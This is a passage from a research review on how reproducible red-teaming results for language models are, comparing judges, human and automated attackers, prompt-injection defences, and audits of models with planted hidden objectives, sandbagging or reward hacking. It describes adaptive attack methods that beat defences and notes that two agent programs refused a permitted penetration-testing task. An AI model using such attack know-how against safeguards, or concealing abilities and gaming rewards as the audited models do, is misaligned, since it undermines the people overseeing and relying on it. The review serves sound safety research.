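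However, changing the judge can shift results a lot. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges on 596 answers labelled by people. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the real successes, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. At the paper's error rates, the classifier would report about 1.17 times the true success rate on those answers, and the chat models at most about 0.8 times. The paper recommends correcting success rates for false alarms, but that alone would not help when a judge misses most real successes.

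In Erez and colleagues' correction, an operator first finds the types of attack on which two judges often disagree. The operator then has an independent language model check those answers and, for each type, keeps the judge that agrees with it more often. On the 22 disputed types, Garak's judges agreed with the checker 72% of the time and Grok 89%. Garak's own rules did better on four types, and agreement peaked at 89.9% when Grok replaced 17 judges. Replacing all of them added $5.25 to a scan that cost a little under $15, while a cheaper selection reached 88.6% agreement for an extra $1.66.

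These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which may share some of Grok's mistakes. As a check, the first author labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. That supports using GPT-5.2 as a reference, but the evidence is limited because human judges often differ and these labels came from one person who helped design the method.

Two teams could therefore run the same scan on the same model, receive identical answers and still publish different success rates because they used different judges. The result would fail to reproduce even though the attacker had not changed. If the teams save the answers, either one can diagnose the problem fairly easily by applying the other's judge to them.

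It is harder to tell why results differ when the judge also guides the attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested five attack methods against one small model, each using a language model judge's scores to decide what to try next. Changing the judge moved each method's reported success rate by 60 to 82 percentage points, in one case from 6% to 88%. Some of the change came from judges marking answers differently, and some came from their scores leading the methods to different attacks. Marking all the final answers with the same judge would separate the two effects.

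## People and attacker models against the same targets

A few studies have tested the same target with different attackers, replacing prepared texts with programs that adapt, or programs with people. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues made both comparisons on 12 existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

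### Static and adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Some of the defences add wording to the prompt to show the model which text to trust. Others train the model on known attacks, put a separate filter around it, or hide a test in the input that reveals whether planted text has taken control of the model. Their developers had mostly tested them with static attacks, which are fixed texts from earlier work, or with general attack programs not adapted to the defence.

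Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In their search program, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising attacks so far, another model scored the results, and the cycle repeated for up to 800 queries per scenario. A second program used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker model by rewarding attacks that come closer to working. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they expected to work best, so the results are not a ranking of the defences.

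Attack success rates passed 90% for most of the 12 defenses. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training against prompt injections, had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Reinforcement learning defeated Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, on every request.

For the prompt-injection defences, the paper also gives results for a static attack and the search program on the same systems. Each rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

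| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

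The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any of the defences helped. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON both stopped the static attack completely, but the search attack broke PIGuard in 71% of scenarios and MELON in 89%.

Part of the gap comes from the attempt budget, since the static attack is a single template and the search had 800 queries. But successful searches against the Gemini systems rarely needed close to that many, with a median of 13 to 46 queries depending on the defence.

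Results also depend on what the attacker knows about the defence, so a test against an uninformed program partly measures how well the developer has kept the design secret. The defence MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares the two runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios with no information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

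### Five hundred people and one program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search program faced 29 scenarios in common. In each of them, at least one contestant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%.

This compares the best result from a crowd with a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The difference between 75% and the program's 69% is about two scenarios, which is too small to show that even the best of the three was a stronger attacker. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

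The paper also describes people as more efficient with queries, but the way it counts queries favours them. Each participant gets the same budget, and a scenario counts as lost if any of them succeeds. If 100 people each use 50 queries, they use 5,000 in total, compared with the program's 800. Nasr and colleagues point out this asymmetry and expect that several independent runs would help the program considerably, because its results vary so much from run to run.

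The contest shows that success rates per submission from an open crowd can be misleading. For each defence, participants faced the same scenario with and without it, and did not know whether a defence was present. With PromptGuard, a filter that screens out suspicious text, their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 23.8%, compared with 9.3% without it. Against Grok 4 it was 8.9%, compared with 1.5%. Rates were higher with the filter for five of the six models.

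A filter that only blocks text cannot make a given attack more likely to work. Unless luck explains the rise, people must have submitted better attacks to the defended version. Perhaps they had practised on the undefended version first, or the weaker players had given up by then. Attacks also succeeded more often with the Protect AI filter on four of six models, and the success rate on the other two was 0.0% with and without it. A reader who overlooked the difference in attacks could conclude from the contest that filters make models less safe.

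### Scale's red teamers in 2024

An earlier comparison had made people look like much stronger attackers than programs. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks by experienced red teamers at Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers. The red teamers tried 240 forbidden requests on defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same one.

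| Defence | People succeeded | At least one of six programs succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

RR and LAT were practically tied against the programs but 24 percentage points apart against people. This looks like a tester-by-model interaction, in which the difference between the defences depends on the kind of attacker, though the evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. At least six red teamers worked on each defence, but the group changed over time, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its members' skill may have varied. Some of the gap could therefore come from different people attacking the two defences.

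They also warn against comparing the human and automated rates directly, because the set-ups differed. People could hold a conversation and adjust the temperature, while each program had to succeed with one message, though some programs had access to the model's internals. People were limited by time, and programs by number of steps. About 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one message, so much of people's advantage may have come from holding a conversation, which a program can also do.

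Scale released the successful attacks as a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. The dataset has been useful for building automated attackers that hold conversations, but it contains no failed attacks, so nobody can use it to calculate how much success rates differed between red teamers.

### Which target looks weaker depends on the program

When programs replace human testers, the results can still depend on which program is used. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight attack methods, each tested on the same four models. Five methods succeeded more often against Llama-3.1-70B than against GPT-4o, and three did the opposite. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own library of strategies, succeeded 67% of the time against Llama and 76% against GPT-4o. Pliny, a collection of ready-made templates, succeeded 63% of the time against Llama and 37% against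 GPT-4o.

The most effective method also changed with the target. AutoDAN-Turbo did better than Pliny on three of the models, but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded 2% of the time and Pliny 14%. Claude was nevertheless the hardest model to break with all eight methods. The choice of method could change the order of Llama and GPT-4o, whose results were close, but not which model ranked as most resistant.

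People and programs also find different tasks hard. *AIRTBench* (2025) gave language models a set of hacking challenges about AI systems that people had already attempted. Only 6% of people solved one called "turtle", which three of the models solved in under 20 minutes. None of the 11 models solved another, "extractor2", though 99 of 444 people did. Whether people or programs do better on a test can therefore depend on which challenges it includes.

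*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that automated attacks did better than manual ones on most challenges, especially those that reward systematic search, but that manual attacks sometimes did better on challenges that required creativity. This comparison may partly reflect who chose each approach, since people who know how to automate an attack may be better attackers to begin with.

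### Running the same attacker again

Using a program instead of people removes some of the variation between testers, but the program's results still vary from run to run. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), a language model tried to manipulate other models through conversation. The researchers repeated six of the tests three times each with identical settings. The standard deviation of the success rate averaged 7.1 percentage points, and the only source of that variation was what the attacker happened to say.

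Those tests were small. The reported averages appear to come from runs of ten tasks in one setting and six in the other, so a single task could change the rate by 10 percentage points in the first and about 17 in the second.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) offers an analogy from ordinary hacking. It covers 400 attempts by language models to break into one unchanging computer system. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs and fully succeeded in 56% of the runs. Across the attacker models, success rates ranged from 25% to 85%. Repeated runs can measure each attacker's average fairly precisely, but they don't reduce the differences between attackers.

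### The same swarm with a stronger model inside

The clearest evidence on that gap comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which kept the attack program the same and changed only the language model that ran it. In the program, 16 agents work in pairs, trying attacks, sharing notes and looking up each other's best results. Each agent has at most 20 attempts per scenario, so the team has up to 320.

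In each of 100 scenarios, the target uses software tools to do a job for a user, and the attackers try to make it use an unrelated tool in a specific way. In one, the target is booking a tutoring session and the attackers want it to record someone's blood pressure. Most of the goals are deliberately harmless, because a model might refuse an obviously criminal instruction even if it is bad at ignoring planted text. The Gemini targets ran without their usual external filters.

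Each pair of agents starts from a strategy in a database the researchers built in earlier runs against an older Gemini model. They froze this database for the main comparison, so success in one scenario could not help the program in the next.

The main measure is the attack resistance rate after 150 attempts (ARR@150), which is the share of scenarios in which none of the first 150 attempts succeeds. It equals 100% minus the attack success rate by goals after 150 attempts, so a higher figure means a stronger target or a weaker attacker.

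| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% |

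None of the three Flash attackers succeeded with an injection against Gemini 4 Argon. When Argon itself is the attacker, injections succeed in 13 of the 100 scenarios within the first 150 attempts and in another 21 by the end of the full budget. A developer who had tested Argon only with Gemini 3.8 Flash could have reported that no injection worked.

The ranking of the targets hardly changes with the attacker. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash swap places, but a difference of three scenarios in 100 could easily be luck. The ranking is more stable than in *AutoRedTeamer*, perhaps because Zhou and colleagues compared different methods, each with its own strengths, while Kurakin and colleagues used one method with better and worse models. The level of resistance is far less stable than the ranking, falling from 73% to 34% for Gemini 3.8 Flash when the attacker changes.

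A newer attacker model is not always stronger. Resistance averaged over the seven targets is 42.1% against both Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so upgrading from 3.6 to 3.7 would have left the test about as hard.

Even this controlled set-up has a repeatability problem. The paper gives 11% in one table and 17% in another for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash. The settings appear to be the same, and the paper doesn't seem to explain the difference. With 100 scenarios, two runs could differ by that much by chance, but one of the figures may also be a clerical error.

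Argon was much less effective with a frozen database. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted it in 34% of scenarios, compared with 5% when Argon started with an empty database and added each success as it went. Real attackers learn from what works, so the second result is probably closer to the danger they pose. But the learning version's attacks in each scenario depend on what happened in earlier ones, a drawback it shares with human testers who remember previous tests.

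### How far success follows the gap in ability

If more capable models are better attackers, it may be possible to predict how well a given attacker will do against a given target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), using four methods that imitate human jailbreaking. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

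Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For a single target, success followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed high while the attacker was the abler of the two and dropped quickly once the target pulled ahead. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, both as fractions, they define the capability gap as

gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

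and their median curve for the success rate *s* is

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. For an attacker with a score of 62%, the curve gives a success rate of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%. Each rate is the share of goals achieved using the best of the four methods, with up to 25 attempts.

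This seems to contradict the comparison of eight attacker models in the first section, where the small Phi-3.5-mini did better than models many times its size. Refusals are one possible reason. Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so Panfilov and colleagues first removed the safety training from their attackers. Without that step, a large model may be a poor tester simply because it refuses.

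The curve also fails for some targets. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores implied, probably because of heavier safety training. The exam is also only an indirect measure of skill at attacking. Attackers' scores in social sciences such as psychology tracked attack success more closely than their scores in science and mathematics, which is consistent with the idea that these attacks work partly by persuasion.

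In one 2026 experiment, changing the judge that guides an attack moved reported success rates by at least 60 points, but the same judge also marked the results. Panfilov and colleagues changed only the guiding judge and had a separate, fixed judge mark every answer. Over 25 attempts, success barely changed. A better guiding judge helped only when they counted just the attack it had ranked highest. This suggests that much of the shift in the earlier experiment came from the marking, at least for attackers like these.

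### Attackers that become less varied

Training can make a language model a better attacker, but it may also narrow what the model tests. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to attack a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini. The attacker earned a reward only when an attack succeeded. After every two rounds of attacker training, the defender trained to refuse the successful attacks.

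Tava did this three times, with 24 attacker updates in each run. Before training, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on at most 4% of the 26 test requests. At the final check, it succeeded on 58% to 85% of them against the original, untrained defender.

To measure variety, Tava used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each request, and the program measured the distance between every pair of them. The attack diversity retention (ADR) compares these distances before and after training:

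ADR = average distance between attacks on the same request after training / the same average before training

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were at the start. The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, a loss of 37% to 39%.

Even before training, pairs of long attacks scored as more alike than pairs of short ones, and attacks grew longer during training, roughly doubling in length in two of the runs. To adjust for this, Tava also compared distances within bands of similar length, weighting each band by how common it was before training. The adjusted values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length accounts for about a fifth of the loss. The adjustment is rough because the longest band had no upper limit and eventually held nearly all the pairs in two of the runs.

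*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that the attacker narrowed even when the defender was not updated, so the narrowing does not depend on the defender closing off the attacker's options. It happened sooner against the fixed defender, with an ADR of 0.50 after 12 updates compared with 0.89 when the defender could adapt. In both cases, ADR ended slightly above 0.5. Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general from the first update onwards. Rewarding only success would therefore push the attacker towards that narrower group, though the experiment did not test this directly.

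By the last few updates against the adapting defender, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded about 62% of the time and the rest about 52%. If that opening made up 85% of attacks and the developer blocked everything that used it, the overall success rate would fall from about 61% to 8%. That drop would overstate the improvement, because attacks with other openings would still work about half the time and the frozen attacker seldom tries them.

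A trained attacker can therefore have a high success rate but find few of a model's weaknesses. A high rate is convincing evidence that a weakness exists, but a low rate after a fix may show only that the developer blocked the one method the attacker had learned. Early in training, attacks can become more successful with less loss of variety. After eight updates in the second study, at least one of eight attacks worked on 92% of requests, and the attacks were still slightly more varied than at the start. Stopping training early, or rewarding variety as well as success, might preserve some coverage.

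Attacker models trained with the same recipe also differed from one another. At the end of the first study's three runs, requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals made up 79%, 63% and 32% of successful attacks, so two laboratories that trained attackers in the same way could end up probing different weaknesses. Two runs in the second study diverged even though they shared a random seed and had identical settings for their first two updates. By the second update, their ADRs were 0.92 and 1.07.

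Tava's experiments used small models, single messages and one automated judge, and nobody checked the attacks by hand. But Kurakin and colleagues also describe low variety as a common limitation of attackers trained this way, so the finding is unlikely to be limited to this pair of models.

### What freezing an attacker costs

A developer can use the same automated attacker again a year later by keeping its model, instructions, strategy database and budget unchanged, which is impossible with a human panel. But the size of any difference measured between two releases still depends on which attacker the developer chose.

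In the swarm results, the rise in resistance from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon depends on the attacker. The rise is 24 percentage points (from 76% to 100%) when Gemini 3.6 Flash is always the attacker, and 53 points (from 34% to 87%) when Argon always is. If the developer instead updates the attacker with each release, so that every model attacks itself, the rise is 14 points (from 73% to 87%). The newer model is more robust in all three cases, but a claim about how much more would be hard to interpret without the attacker's name and version.

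The weaker frozen attacker also cannot detect a further improvement in Argon's defenses, or a modest decline, because it already scores zero against Argon. Panfilov and colleagues predict that any attacker whose ability stays fixed will reach this point as targets improve. They include people, whom they represent by an exam score of 89.8%. The prediction is more convincing for a frozen program than for people, who learn from each other and carry tricks from one target to the next, which a single exam score does not capture.

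Attackers outside the laboratory keep improving, so a model that scores 100% against last year's attack program may be no safer from this year's. Running the new attacker on both the old and new releases, as the swarm study does, keeps the comparison fair and the test hard, but this is possible only while the old release is still available.

Kurakin and colleagues could rerun almost none of the earlier adaptive attackers on new models, because most researchers withhold the code or the trained model for fear of misuse. The only open attacker they found succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its defences on. Their own program, running on an open-weight model, succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. Both numbers are small, but they suggest that the attackers outsiders can rerun find the least.

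## Several independent testers given one target

The most direct way to measure reproducibility is to give the same target to several testers who don't share their findings, and compare what they report. Open competitions don't do this, because participants choose their own targets. No published study appears to have given one language model to several independent human red teams with equal access and equal time. The closest cases are an Anthropic experiment with four teams, later experiments with automated testers, and a comparison of professional hackers on a university network.

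### Four teams and a planted flaw

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe this "auditing game" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The teams did not know the objective or how the researchers had instilled it.

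Three teams found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the behaviour in conversation and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send messages to the model and did not find the objective.

We can't tell from this result how much the teams differed in skill, because the team that failed also had the least access. Access to the training data might by itself explain why the other three succeeded and this one didn't. The sample is also very small. Three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 29% for teams with full access. Separating skill from access would require several teams at each level of access.

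The game does have a known right answer, which ordinary red teaming lacks. In ordinary red teaming, a clean result may mean that the model has no flaw or that the testers missed it. When a flaw has been planted, every failure to report it is a miss, so researchers can measure how often testers miss a flaw of that kind.

A test can show whether testers raise false alarms only if some of the models have no planted flaw. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners included models with and without a flaw in a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One group trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers. A second group of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify which models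 sandbagged.

The testers identified one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly flagged all three sound models, so they classified one model in five correctly. Calling every model a sandbagger would have been right about two. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, which often brings out a concealed ability. They classified two models correctly, including the sandbagger they had missed. The extra access probably helped, but the same people were also spending more time on the same models. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate detection rates from a single team.

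### One automated auditor with different tools

An automated tester can repeat an audit often enough to measure the effect of access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was further trained not to admit it. An auditor run by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which succeeded if any of them was right.

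With ordinary chat alone, the auditor found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It succeeded in 58.0% of runs in the most successful set-up, where a helper model wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The auditor was the same in both cases, so the 22.5-percentage-point gap comes from access alone.

More access did not always help. When the auditor had to write those openings itself, it did no better than with chat. A tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the auditor's success rate to 22.3%. The auditor had trouble using some tools and separating useful evidence from noise. Giving every red team the same tools therefore wouldn't make them equally effective if only some knew how to use the tools.

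The ranking of two set-ups could also depend on which flaw the researchers had planted. With chat alone, the auditor identified a behaviour called "Animal Welfare" in 60 of 64 runs and one called "Defer To Users" in 17. When it could also read summaries from Petri, an open-source program in which one model invents scenarios to test another, it identified "Animal Welfare" in only 37 runs but "Defer To Users" in 41.

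Models that had learned a planted behaviour from documents describing it were also easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on the first group but brought much smaller gains on the second. A miss rate measured on planted flaws is a good guide to real flaws only if the two are about equally hard to find, which is difficult to check for a flaw that nobody has found.

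### Two automated auditors on the same targets

*AuditBench* used one auditor throughout, so it doesn't measure differences between auditors. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a study of several independent testers given one target, though its testers were programs. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each used Petri to audit the same two targets, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5 itself. Auditors had up to 60 turns per audit, and the researchers ran nearly every combination 20 times. The same three judge models scored all the audits.

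The clearest results concern reward hacking, in which a model completes an impossible coding task through an unintended workaround. Scores run from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more reward hacking. The auditors had either no extra material, a real codebase to make their scenarios more realistic, or transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark.

| Material given to the auditor | DeepSeek, audited by GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek, audited by Grok | Grok, audited by GPT-5.6 | Grok, audited by Grok |
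|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Codebase | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Transcripts | 4.8 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 9.1 |

Without extra material, GPT-5.6 brought out hardly any reward hacking in either target, while Grok brought out a moderate amount in both. Slater and colleagues suggest trying several auditor models in a pilot before the main study.

With the codebase, the auditors' scores were almost the same, but mainly because every score fell close to the minimum. Transcripts raised all four scores and left a gap of two to three points between the auditors. For GPT-5.6 auditing Grok, adding transcripts changed the score by 4.4 points, while switching to the other auditor changed it by 3.1.

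Most of that increase seems to have come from the benchmark's abstract, which the researchers had included with the transcripts, because the abstract alone raised the scores nearly as much. A short description of what to look for can therefore matter more than the choice of tester. But the effect did not carry over to a second test that described reward hacking in other terms, so it may depend heavily on wording.

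Individual runs also varied a lot. The published margin of error for Grok auditing itself implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between runs, so with a single run per auditor, chance could easily have hidden a three-point gap or doubled it. Twenty runs are enough to establish that these two auditors differ, but two auditors are too few to estimate how much auditors differ in general.

A tester may also be unable to do the job at all. Slater and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.6 out of their analysis of whether targets would follow harmful instructions, because safeguards blocked its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk unless it had the codebase.

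### Keeping the conditions equal

Technical accidents can look like differences in skill. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85 of 100 hacking runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 61. But an outage at Anthropic cut short Claude's other 39 runs, and Claude would rank first if only its uninterrupted runs counted. Claude was also mistakenly run at a higher temperature than the other models, so even that ranking is uncertain.

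Government institutes also got different results when they independently tested the same language model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks in late 2024. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore initially reported 89.9% correct, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%.

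The three teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs had extracted the model's answers differently and had set different limits on answer length. After the corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. The questions were fixed, so there were no differences in attacker skill. Independent red teams could have the same technical mismatches and would also differ as attackers.

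A larger joint exercise in 2025 did not compare testers either. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the institutes that worked on cybersecurity began with a shared set-up, then each changed different settings, such as the temperature or the tools available. This was a sensible way to learn which settings matter, but any difference between institutes in those later runs could come from the settings rather than the testers.

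### How much two testers' lists overlap

Two testers can report the same number of failures and have none in common. Pairwise overlap measures how similar their lists are:

overlap = failures that both testers found / failures that at least one of them found

Suppose Asha finds failures 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a chatbot, and Ben finds 4, 5 and 6. They share two of the six failures, so their overlap is 33%. With more than two testers, the usual summary is the average overlap over all pairs.

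Ben found three failures and Asha found five, so their overlap could not exceed 60% even if Asha had found all three of Ben's. A low overlap can therefore mean that one tester found fewer failures than the other.

The overlap also depends on who decides whether two entries describe the same failure. If a colleague decides that Ben's failure 6 is Asha's failure 3 worded differently, they share three failures out of five, and the overlap rises from 33% to 60%. This decision is harder than usual when testing language models, because one underlying weakness can produce harmful answers on many subjects.

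Usability researchers, who study how easy products are to use, have measured how much evaluators' findings overlap for decades. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four recorded sessions of people using a product. Of the 93 problems the evaluators found in total, only 20% appeared on all four lists and 46% appeared on just one. Since the recordings were the same, the differences came entirely from what each evaluator noticed and counted as a problem.

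Hertzum and Jacobsen later reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* and found that evaluators using the same method on the same product identified markedly different problems. This was true of both experienced and novice evaluators, and of both severe and cosmetic problems. The research firm MeasuringU, in *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, reports that agreement between evaluators in Hertzum and Jacobsen's review ranged from 5% to 65%. It adds that an evaluator who does well on one product will not necessarily do well on the next, which is the usability equivalent of a tester-by-model interaction.

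According to MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, Hertzum and Jacobsen considered using kappa, the statistic from the 2022 crowdworker study, but decided it would not work for this purpose. Kappa requires the number of cases in which both people answered no. When two evaluators each list the problems they found, that is the number of problems both missed, which nobody knows unless the problems were planted.

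### Ten professionals on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the kind of study that red teaming lacks. Its target was a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, not a language model, so it shows how to measure how much testers' results differ but not how large the differences would be for a chatbot.

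Ten professional penetration testers, who are hired to break into organisations' systems and report the weaknesses, each received $2,000, the same instructions and the same type of computer. Each had about ten hours to work, spread over up to four days. They sent their findings to the researchers, who worked with the university's IT staff to check them.

Each person reported between 3 and 13 valid vulnerabilities, and together they found 49 different ones. The published list contains 69 valid findings by people, so the average person found about seven, or 14% of the 49. The two most productive people each found 27%. Active time, measured by typing, did not correlate with success.

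Most participants found the same two serious weaknesses, but their findings otherwise overlapped little. Matching the entries by title and score reproduces the total of 49 and suggests that about 40 were found by only one person each. On that matching, the average overlap between two participants is roughly 10%, near the bottom of the range for usability studies. The two people with 13 findings each appear to have had none in common, so a client who hired only one of them would have learned of 13 real problems and missed the other 13.

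Some of this spread comes from the size of the target. Nobody can examine 8,000 machines closely in ten hours, so two equally skilled people could easily end up in different parts of the network. Testers' results might overlap more if the target were a single chatbot with a short list of forbidden goals. Conditions also weren't perfectly equal, since one participant did a good deal of research on the network before receiving the computer, and finished first.

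Overlap can also give a rough estimate of how much everyone has missed. If two testers work independently and every vulnerability is equally easy to find, the total is approximately

total = (first tester's findings × second tester's findings) / shared findings.

One of the professionals found eight vulnerabilities and another found seven, with two in common, which gives an estimate of 28 in total. The full group found 49, so the estimate is far too low. The formula fails here because the vulnerabilities were not equally easy to find. Both testers found the obvious ones, which raised their overlap and lowered the estimate. The same bias would affect red teams that all try the well-known jailbreaks first.

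### How the scoring changes the order

A count of findings treats a minor information leak like full control of a server. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each finding points for technical difficulty and for severity. If *D* is the difficulty of detecting a vulnerability and *E* the difficulty of exploiting it, both on a scale of 1 to 10, the points for difficulty are

*D* + *E*, if the tester exploited the vulnerability

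*D* − 0.2 × *E*, if the tester only confirmed that it existed.

Severity adds 8 points for a critical vulnerability, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding. A critical flaw that exposed a database's passwords had *D* = 4 and *E* = 4, so the tester who exploited it earned 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 points. A low-severity encryption weakness had *D* = 2 and *E* = 8. The tester who reported it confirmed it but did not exploit it, and earned 2 − 1.6 + 2 = 2.4 points.

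Testers' total scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4, and their ranking depends on the scoring rule. Two testers had 13 findings each. The first scored higher on severity alone, 64 points to 44, but the second scored higher when difficulty also counted, 111.4 to 85.8. Ranking testers by skill therefore requires deciding what counts as skill, and a different client might reasonably prefer the tester who found more critical flaws.

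### Programs on the same network

Lin and colleagues also had AI agents test the network. Their own program, ARTEMIS, directs a team of agents, and they counted only its findings from the first ten hours. One version, using models from several companies, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall with 95.2 points. Another version, using only GPT-5, submitted the same number of reports, but more were false alarms, and it scored 53.2 points.

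GPT-5 scored 38.6 points inside OpenAI's Codex program and 19.4 inside another called CyAgent. Two other programs refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals. The model's name is therefore not enough to describe an automated tester. But each set-up ran only once, so the exact gaps between the programs might change if the tests were repeated.

The people and ARTEMIS missed different flaws. Six of the ten professionals broke into a server-management device through its web page. None of them got into an older device with the same weakness, because their browsers wouldn't load its outdated page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the older device from the command line. Ten more people with the same browsers might also have failed to get in, however independently they worked. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed the remote-access flaw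 that eight of the ten people found.

The researchers then chose four vulnerabilities that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and ran the GPT-5 version again with hints of varying detail. It found each of the four at least once. This suggests its main difficulty was recognising where to look, since it could carry out the attacks once it had a hint. The same method would work when the target is a language model. If one red team finds a failure and another misses it, giving the second team a hint would help show whether it lacked the skill to produce the failure or had never thought to try.

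## Comparing releases and laboratories from their system cards

Most readers see red-team results in system cards, where developers usually compare a new model with the one it replaces. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the new model as more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is more cautious. It reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, but adds that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some settings.

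The value of such a claim depends on whether the same tester attacked both models under the same conditions. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published three weeks earlier, has enough detail to check this.

### From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

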